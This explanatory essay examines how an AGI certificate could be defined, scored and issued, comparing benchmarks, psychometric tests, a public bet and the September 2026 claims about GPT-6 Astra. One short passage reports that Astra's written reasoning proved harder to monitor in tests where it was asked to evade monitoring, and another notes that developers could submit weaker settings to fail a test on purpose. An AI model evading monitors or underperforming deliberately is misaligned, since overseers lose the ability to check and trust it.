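# Certifying artificial general intelligence: how a pass mark could be set and who should run the test

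## What would it mean to certify a system as AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. To certify a system as AGI, an authorised body would test it against a published standard and formally state that it had passed. No such body exists, and researchers have not agreed on a standard. People still announce that AGI has arrived. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia did so within days of each other, about the same model, without naming a test.

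Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces the term to a small community of researchers who still hoped to build thinking machines during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a low point for the field. The word "general" distinguishes such machines from narrow ones such as chess programs. A system's breadth is separate from its level of skill. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models could attempt almost any task in words, though clumsily. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models several years ago. Joscha Bach, one of the pioneers of AGI research, would not call even today's systems AGI, because they have to train on vast amounts of internet data before they can reason.

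### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. When reporters on a media call asked Greg Brockman, the company's president, whether the model was AGI, he answered, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Android Authority, but he did not declare it on OpenAI's behalf. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left it "up to the reader to decide". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack cited in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

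Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said "we're into the AGI era now", but suggested that the model to cross most people's threshold could be the previous one, Astra or the next. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the talk of an era as a claim about history, like talk of the smartphone era, and distinguishes it from a report that somebody measured Astra and it passed. That distinction seems right, and it matters for certification because an examiner can only pass or fail a particular system.

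OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Journalists comparing Brockman's remark with the company's own definition of AGI cited three different versions. Business Standard quoted the OpenAI Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin's version was systems that are generally smarter than humans. Fortune (2026) recalled a version that required systems to perform at least as well as humans at all economically valuable work. A system could easily meet the first definition and fail the last.

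Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", congratulating OpenAI and mentioning the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which it had trained Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes his financial interest in the claim. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and the further 400,000 processors that Huang promised in the same post are future sales. He was replying to the chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The chief executive had called the town "the birthplace of AGI" while Crusoe was raising about $3 billion. Huang had also made an AGI claim in March, based on an AI agent called OpenClaw, and had since told investors on an earnings call that the milestone was senseless, as TechSpot reported. He may still be right about Astra, but a buyer would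 want confirmation from someone who was not selling the chips.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports the exchange but, as its title shows, does not side with Marcus on whether AGI has arrived. It complains that independent critics keep changing the standard for AGI to require abilities that look more like superintelligence.

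Much of the excitement came from a score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize foundation, which builds and runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best score in each. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% in the second harness, where features OpenAI had designed for it also let it keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score.

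ARC Prize was impressed that Astra, with the second harness, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But the foundation also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The benchmark's environments have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, though it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. By ARC Prize's own account, then, failing the benchmark could be grounds for rejecting a candidate, but a high score is not enough to certify one as AGI.

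### Certificates, licences, registers and audits

Four kinds of official attention run together in this debate, and they commit a government to quite different things.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that something meets a published standard. For example, an inspector checks a farm against written rules before its milk can carry an organic label, but a farmer who fails or never applies may still sell ordinary milk. A licence is legal permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A bar, for instance, needs one from the local authority to serve alcohol. Registration puts a name on an official list and involves no judgement of quality, as when a clerk registers a new company without asking whether its products are any good. In an audit, an outsider examines records and practices, as an accountant does with a charity's books, and reports on them without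 awarding a title, though a bad report can do a lot of damage.

Astra's launch involved weak versions of two of these. ARC Prize acted somewhat like a certifier, since it was an outside body running a test under published conditions, but it has no official authority and sets no score at which a system would count as AGI. The US government's part was closer to an audit. Brockman told reporters that officials had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. As Constantin points out, that review is voluntary and explicitly not a clearance for release, and the European Commission can use its own powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

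### Certifying ability and certifying safety

A certificate could attest that a system is general or that it is safe enough to release. These are different claims, though they are easy to confuse because the same companies and models come up in discussions of both. A program that could only break into computers would fail any test of generality but might still be far too dangerous to release. The early language models, if Agüera y Arcas is right about them, were general but rather weak. A high score is also a good result on a test of ability, but on a safety test of, say, writing working cyberattacks, it is a reason to hold the model back.

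OpenAI formally designated Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity in the same week that it left readers to judge whether the system had general intelligence. The designation comes from its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes it as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. As a result of the designation, OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing, and the public version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. This process still falls well short of independent certification because OpenAI wrote the standard and announced the result itself, although outside experts carried out some of the assessments.

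OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where the model was asked to evade monitoring. Safety officials would want to know this, but a certificate of ability would also have left it out, because a test of generality doesn't need to measure how easily a model can be monitored.

The best-known proposals for official approval of advanced AI are about safety, even when their proponents talk freely about AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would set up an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability, enforce safety standards and revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent oversight body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. "AGI certification" is a poor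 name for either scheme, because both are licences concerned with conduct and risk, and neither would require an official to rule that a model was generally intelligent. It remains an open question whether a government has any use for such a ruling or should instead regulate particular dangerous capabilities and uses.

### What the certificate would be for

There are three jobs that a certificate of AGI might do, and different people have wanted each of them.

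The first purpose is to settle a public claim. Marcus's protest amounts to a demand for this, and he has partly met it himself. With Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, he drew up ten very different tasks and proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), written in response to Brockman and Huang, compares Astra's results with that list and many older proposals, from Alan Turing's imitation game onwards, and notes that none of them is generally accepted. A certificate of this sort would work like the organic label, with no legal force but some commercial value. That value could be considerable, since Musser credits the term "AGI" with steering trillions of dollars of investment. A standard fixed in advance would also answer Forrester's complaint, because it would bind sceptics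 as well as the people selling the systems.

The second use of certification is in contracts. Two parties can agree to transfer money or rights when AGI arrives, and they then need someone to decide when it has. OpenAI and Microsoft once had such a trigger in their partnership agreement, but Brockman told reporters in September that it was gone. Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks serve the same purpose on a smaller scale, since the two men have a bet on them. Parties to such agreements care more about getting a final, dated verdict than about whether the scientific community agrees with it.

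The third job is to trigger legal duties, such as inspection, reporting or a ban on release without permission. Altman and the two senators wanted such duties, though not with general intelligence as the trigger. The idea has gained support inside the industry since then. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter in July 2026 that asked the US government to pace AI development, and on the day of Huang's post he published an essay that called for extreme caution. A government that followed this advice would have to define the trigger, which could be a finding of AGI or a capability threshold, meaning a level of one specific ability such as cyberattack.

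A developer's incentives depend on which of these purposes the certificate serves. One seeking publicity or investment hopes to pass. If passing brings inspections and delays, the same developer would be better off failing, and failing deliberately can be easy. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning-effort setting and 17.5% at the low one, so a company that wanted a poor result could submit the low setting. In a contract, one side may want a pass and the other a fail.

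Whatever the job, whoever issues the certificate has to decide where to set the pass mark. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whole office workflows. Someone would have to decide whether a high score in mathematics can make up for a lower one in office work, and what score is enough in each. The pass mark would also have to specify the test conditions, because with a mark of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have failed in one harness and passed in the other.

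The other problem is who applies the pass mark. Of the people who judged Astra in September, Brockman runs the company that made it, Huang supplied the chips, and Marcus stands to win or lose money on the outcome. ARC Prize is better placed than any of them, though its own Greg Kamradt gave an admiring quotation for OpenAI's launch page. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI.

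## What would the test have to measure?

People have disagreed about the meaning of AGI for as long as the term has existed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant a machine that could rival the human brain and be used in practically any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, coined the term independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The book defined AGI as a system that could solve many kinds of problem and learn to solve kinds it had not known about when it was created. An examiner using Gubrud's definition would give the machine jobs to do, while one using Goertzel's would give it unfamiliar problems.

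Many claims of AGI rest on a looser definition than either of these, which is that a system beats most people at many tasks. This definition lets the person making the claim pick the tasks, even after the system is built. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares the rival definitions and considers the case for this one. If a system does expert work across a wide range of paid mental jobs, its generality can seem obvious and a demand for further proof needlessly metaphysical. A usable standard still has to take the choice of tasks away from the claimant, and researchers have tried several ways to do this.

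### Doing paid work

The OpenAI Charter bases its definition on economically valuable work. Business Standard splits the definition into two requirements: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must work without a person directing every action. To run such a test, an examiner would have to list occupations, collect real assignments from each, and give the same assignments to the system and to people who do them for a living. The system would pass if it outperformed the people on "most" of the work.

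The Charter's wording leaves nearly all of this open. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and a system that handled every well-paid desk job but could not clean a hospital ward might pass if the test counted wages but fail if it counted hours. Aguilera Briones adds that the examiner would need rules on quality, supervision, cost and time. Small differences in wording can change the result greatly. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, while the date for even odds of full automation of labour was 2116.

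Some forecasters use a more precise version, which requires AI to be able to automate more than 90% of economic roles as they stood in 2025. They count a role once automation is feasible, even if no employer has adopted it. The examiner therefore doesn't have to wait for companies to start using the system, but it is hard to show that a system could do a job without trying it in that job.

The case for an economic standard is that it measures what most people care about. If AGI matters because of its effect on work, the direct test is to give it work. Even Burnell and colleagues, who favour cognitive tests, insist on trying a system on its intended workflows before deployment, partly because such trials can help predict economic effects.

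The main weakness of a test based on economic value is that economic value is not a mental ability. A system can replace a worker because it is cheap and runs around the clock, without matching the worker's mind, and it can match people at things that nobody pays for. A labour ministry might not mind the difference, but a body that certifies general intelligence would have to, since it could otherwise pass a system because it is cheap.

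### Climbing a ladder of levels

As Aguilera Briones describes it, Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, first presented in 2023, rates a system's performance and breadth separately and sets no single threshold. The performance grades, from lowest to highest, are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and each can apply to a narrow or a general system. The framework rates autonomy on a separate scale, so an examiner need not decide whether a system that waits for instructions can be AGI.

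DeepMind's researchers placed the leading language models of the time at the lowest general level, "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached the next level, "Competent AGI", which is closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. A certifier using this scale would probably set the pass mark at "Competent".

Grading AGI in levels leaves less to argue about, because critics who want the term to mean something more ambitious can point to a higher level without denying that a system has reached a lower one.

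Nobody can take this test yet, because the researchers set out requirements for a future collection of benchmarks but did not supply the collection. They also defined the levels by human percentiles, and an examiner would have to work out in more detail how a percentile on particular tasks translates into a level.

### Passing the tests that psychologists give to people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. It scores systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. These come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built over about a century by giving people many different tests and analysing which results correlate.

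| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems without a learned routine | 0% | 7% |
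| Working memory | Holding and updating information in active attention | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
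| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A score of 100% means AGI. Each ability counts for at most 10%, so a machine that is brilliant at mathematics cannot make up for forgetting every conversation. GPT-5 would have scored no more than 90% even if it had been perfect at everything except storing new memories. These scores describe two models that OpenAI has since replaced.

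Many of the test items are fairly ordinary. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Other tasks include remembering the gist of a story, recalling a collection of voices, keeping a musical beat and moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as touch and motor skill because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They also don't claim to predict how much work a system could automate.

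A major advantage of this approach is that psychologists fixed the list of abilities before the debate over GPT-5, so a developer can't drop an ability its model lacks. Testing abilities separately also makes it harder for a system to compensate for a weakness by getting to the answer another way.

But a test designed for people may measure something different in a machine. Suppose an examiner reads out a string of digits and asks for them in reverse order. A person has to hold the digits in mind, while a language model may have the whole string available as text. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that a century of testing people does not establish that the same items measure the same property in an artificial system. Burnell and colleagues object that existing attempts, including this one, which they name, neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare machines with people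 robustly enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone may assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They see this as an advantage, since a fixed set of questions is narrower and easier to outgrow. But it creates a practical difficulty for a certifier, because two honest assessors could choose different material and arrive at different totals.

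### Drawing a profile

Burnell and colleagues also divide the mind into ten parts, but they don't add the scores together. Eight of the parts are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these at once.

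The list from Burnell and colleagues overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but a system could do well on one and badly on the other. Speed makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. But they count controlling a body or robot as a form of generation, and they list attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate categories.

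The assessment has three stages. Examiners first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning the developer has never seen them and they have never been in the training data, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, since a quirk of a multiple-choice test can raise or lower a system's score. The examiners then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats in each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

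The requirement about tools is harder to apply than it sounds. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches, not what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They accept that each test will need its own decision about which tools to allow.

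The test gives each system a profile of its results in ten faculties, with no overall pass or fail. A system below the median person in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten does at least as well as half the sample in each faculty. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. The profile should also show how uncertain each result is, partly because a generative model can perform very differently on the same task from one attempt to the next.

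Burnell and colleagues do give a partial verdict, writing that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty has clearly not matched the generality of human intelligence. A certifier could use that to refuse a certificate, but would need to find a rule for granting one elsewhere.

A profile is more useful than a total for an official deciding where a system can be trusted. A hospital can't tell from a score of 57% that the system cannot remember what happened yesterday. But a court ruling on a contract needs a yes or a no. The larger problem for now is that much of the test does not exist. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks were fully public, so a model might already have seen the answers. DeepMind is working with academics on held-out replacements.

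### Learning something new

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skills on tasks it was not prepared for, rather than how well it performs. By this measure, a program that needed ten million games to become a chess champion could be less intelligent than a child who learned to play passably in an afternoon.

The benchmarks apply the definition through puzzles that are meant to be easy for people but hard to solve by memory or brute force. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the organisers of ARC-AGI-2, the second generation, kept only tasks that at least two untrained members of the public had solved. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored only 24% on the private set. The third generation replaces static puzzles with small interactive worlds. According to ARC Prize, a player in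 these worlds must explore to obtain information, build a model that predicts what will happen, work out the goal, and plan a route to it while correcting mistakes.

The benchmark has no pass mark for AGI, but its approach catches a failure that other tests can miss. A system may score highly on familiar kinds of question and still fail on unfamiliar ones, which a general intelligence will often meet.

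Critics usually object that ARC Prize's benchmark may measure only a talent for one family of puzzles. Its defenders reply that the puzzles are deliberately diverse and that ordinary people find them easy, so a machine that fails them has a real gap. That is a good argument for taking failure seriously, but it is much less useful for interpreting success, because a system could master the puzzles and still struggle in an open-ended job. ARC Prize also rebuilds the benchmark as AI improves, and scores on successive generations cannot be compared directly.

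### Ten tasks and a bet

The list on which Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have their bet is much less theoretical. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten things that an AI might do:

- follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions;
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
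- write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the quality found in the *New York Times*, without obvious fabrications;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer prize, with little or no human help;
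- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same terms;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, on the same terms;
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins the bet if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide, and it may take months and consult anyone. The judges are to consider whether each task is feasible with modest resources, for which the two men suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The terms allow some tailoring to a task, but not ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because progress in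 hardware is unpredictable and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

The list's strength is that anyone can understand it. It covers very different activities and was on record long before the claims of September 2026. People on both sides of the argument have also staked money and their reputations on it.

It makes an odd pass mark, however. By the two men's own account, four of the tasks could be expected of ordinary adults, two need experts, and four push the limits of the most proficient people. A system that could do everything an ordinary adult and an expert can do would complete six tasks and still need two from the top group to pass. This supports Forrester's complaint about superintelligence. Forrester also points out that Marcus helped to write the psychometric definition. The rule is also lenient in one respect, because a system could pass without being able to follow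 a film or a novel.

### How GPT-6 Astra does

GPT-6 Astra does not clearly meet any of these standards. The AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September 2026, a week after the model's release, and had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain by how they designed it. The society adds that Astra had not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

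Astra has not been tested against the Charter's definition. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and did less well on whole workflows. OpenAI reports that Astra completes computer tasks in about 40 minutes each, compared with 75 for the previous model. These are signs of progress towards autonomous work, but to judge whether Astra meets the definition, an examiner would still need tasks from a much wider range of occupations and results from people who do those tasks for a living.

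Astra can't be placed on DeepMind's AGI scale either, because there is no agreed set of tests for its levels. DeepMind gave the "Emerging" label to much older models, so it would be unfair to apply it to Astra.

The evidence the AGI Society gathered is also too limited for a verdict under the psychometric definition. It covers reasoning, browsing, computer use, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Most of that is little help in judging musical rhythm, reaction time or whether Astra can remember what it learned last week, each of which belongs to an ability worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-5's 57% cannot substitute for Astra's missing score. The evidence is too limited for DeepMind's newer profile as well, which needs benchmarks that its authors were still building in March.

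ARC-AGI-3 offers the best evidence that Astra is an AGI. The benchmark tests how efficiently a system learns, and Astra took a remarkable 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than human players, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But ARC Prize expects an AGI to solve the benchmark in the Standard harness, where Astra fell well short. By that standard, Astra is not yet an AGI.

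Marcus also says no, though his count has changed. On the day of Astra's release, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. A few days later, Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported him as saying that Astra met only one or two of his ten points. Both counts are well below eight, but the judges have not ruled, and Marcus is a party to the bet.

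The mathematics task shows why the details of a test matter. In the same month, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that OpenAI then used Astra to turn it into a checkable form. Astra's part seems much like the tenth task, but Marcus and Brundage had proposed a test of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with success on all 20. A certificate for Astra also could not count the discovery itself, if it survives scrutiny, because the other model made it.

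Only the loose claim that a system beats most people at many tasks is easy to confirm, provided its supporters choose the tasks. Aguilera Briones reached the same conclusion about an earlier generation of systems, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

### Which definitions could settle a dispute?

Aguilera Briones judges the definitions by whether they could settle a public argument, rather than whether they capture the essence of intelligence. The method, DAF-AGI, has five criteria. The definition must lead to a test whose outcome competent people would agree on. It must require breadth, either with domains fixed in advance or with transfer to unfamiliar conditions. It must state whether the system has to set its own goals or may just respond to prompts. It must specify the standard of comparison, such as the median adult or the expert. Finally, it must keep the same meaning over time, so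 that nobody can change it once the results are in.

| Definition | Agreed test | Breadth | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Paid work (OpenAI Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric battery | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
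| Learning new tasks (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring, and says no independent raters have tried the method to see whether they would agree. The table is therefore best read as a structured opinion. The method also records who wrote each definition, who gains from it and who may revise it, but does not score these facts.

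The psychometric battery and ARC-AGI seem to deserve their joint lead, but some of the marks seem generous. Aguilera Briones gives the battery a high mark for an agreed test because psychologists have a long record of building reliable ones. But Hendrycks and colleagues let assessors pick their own materials, and competent people could disagree about which to use. With ARC-AGI, by contrast, two laboratories can run the test and agree on the score, but they have no rule for deciding from that score whether a system is AGI.

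The bet was not among the definitions that Aguilera Briones scored. It would score fairly well on stability, since its terms are public and dated and the two men labelled their later clarifications. It would score worse on having an agreed test, because reasonable judges could argue at length about whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar. Marcus and Brundage deal with this by giving the judges broad discretion. That works between two people who have agreed to accept the result, but a company that stood to lose a licence over the same judgement would probably go to court.

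Some researchers argue against choosing any one definition, because deciding which abilities count as intelligence is partly a choice of values that testing cannot settle. Aguilera Briones accepts much of this but still wants a procedure, because contracts and regulations may need an answer. The right procedure would depend on its purpose. A standard for settling a contract has to avoid false positives, whereas a government that wanted an early warning might accept a few, and would judge these definitions differently.

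People said that Astra's predecessors outperformed a well-educated adult, the same standard that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. Others could dispute the claim because nobody had fixed beforehand how to judge it. It could be true if the test counted the tasks on which the systems won, but it was false if they had to win on every ability, because they stored no long-term memories at all. Aguilera Briones doesn't say which reading is correct, and points out that nobody has the job of deciding.

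## Which people is the machine compared with, and would they pass?

Whether a machine reaches "human level" can depend on which people it is compared with. In 2023, Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry designed to be hard even for someone with a search engine. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the subject got 65% right. Highly educated people from other fields got 34%, although they could use the web and spent over half an hour on the average question. Guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 got 39%, which was better than the people from other fields but far below those trained in the subject.

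Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that "human-level intelligence" cannot define AGI, because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has agreed how to combine their abilities into one standard. People also aren't general in any formal sense, since they do well at what their surroundings prepared them for and fail at long sums that are trivial for a machine. A certifier can answer the first objection by naming the group, the tasks and the tools, but the people in that group may still fail the test because their own abilities aren't general.

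### Ordinary adults, educated adults and experts

The least demanding of the usual comparisons is with the median adult. Burnell and colleagues set their baseline slightly higher, at a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school or the equivalent. They want a broad sample, but they limit it to educated adults because they also want to know how a system will cope in real situations, which often call for knowledge that people acquire by adulthood and through formal education. The requirement excludes a large part of the world's adults, many of whom run farms and businesses well.

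Hendrycks and colleagues set a still higher standard, the well-educated adult. They count only abilities that such people frequently have, and exclude what they call a superhuman aggregate of everyone's knowledge and skills. Without this limit, the machine would have to match the combined abilities of a large group that includes surgeons, tax lawyers and people who read Hungarian, which no single adult could do.

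An expert standard may be higher than any one person could meet. The experts who took GPQA, a test covering biology, physics and chemistry, were tested as experts only in their own subjects. A physicist who tried the biology questions would have counted as a non-expert. Probably none of them could have matched the experts in all three sciences, as a machine would have to do. If the standard is the best person in each field, no human who ever lived would pass. Burnell and colleagues mention a version of this, in which a system would have to equal the highest score in the sample on every faculty, but they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. British legislators made a similar choice on a smaller scale when they set the standard for automated vehicles at a careful and competent driver rather than an average one.

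### Ten medians

A certifier who wanted to set a pass mark using DeepMind's ten-faculty profile would probably require a score above the human median in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues don't propose this as a definition of AGI, though they expect a system that met it to perform well in many real situations. Fewer than half of people would pass, because the half who score above the median differs from one faculty to the next.

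If the ten faculties were independent, a person's chance of being above the median in all of them would be (1/2)^10, which is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. This figure is calculated rather than measured, because nobody has yet given the full set of tests to a sample of people.

However, people who reason well also tend to remember well, which helps the same people pass test after test. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, exactly 1 in 11 people would pass.

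In a simple model, the median score in each of the ten faculties is zero, and a person's score is the sum of two independent parts drawn from the same bell curve. One part, G, is general and counts in all ten faculties. The other is specific to the faculty, so each person has ten of these. Scores in any two faculties then have a correlation of 0.5. A person beats the median in a faculty when G plus the specific part is above zero, that is, when the specific part is greater than minus G. A person passes the whole test when all ten specific parts are greater than minus G. Because the bell curve is symmetrical around zero, minus G behaves like an eleventh independent draw from it. Each of the eleven draws is equally likely to be the lowest, so the person has a 1 in 11 chance of passing.

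The same method gives the share of people who would pass at other correlations:

| Correlation between every pair of faculties | People above the median in all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 0.6 | 12.8% |
| 0.7 | 17.3% |
| 1 | 50% |

Real correlations seem to fall around the middle of the table. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (2008) separately scores verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. These scores correlated with one another at roughly 0.45 to 0.65 in the American sample its publisher used to standardise the test. DeepMind's list also includes social cognition, which appears to be less closely tied to the rest. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies of a test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes, and found a correlation with intelligence of only about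 0.24. The pass rate would be near half only if all ten faculties were almost perfectly correlated. Nobody has measured all ten together, so 1 in 11 is only a reasonable guess.

The pass mark would have to be much lower for most people to meet it. If scores on the ten tests had correlations of 0.5 with one another, half of people would pass all ten only if the mark in each were at about the 14th percentile. Only about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten.

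### Solved by someone, or by most people

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the benchmarks that come closest to measuring general intelligence, as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each item. The figure doesn't show that a typical person could solve every item, or that any one person has.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people from a wide range of occupations, who worked alone at computers for 90 minutes and earned a fee plus $5 for each correct task. On the tasks in the final benchmark, 75% of attempts succeeded, averaged by task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, puts the average individual's score at 60%. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated* says its author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems, and doubted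 that anybody could. A system that scored 80% would be well ahead of the average person who took the test, but would appear to be below human level on a chart with "human" marked at 100%.

ARC Prize ran larger human tests for the third generation of its benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on it, records 2,893 attempts by 486 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each environment, and ARC Prize considered the environment for inclusion only if at least two of them finished all its levels the first time they saw it.

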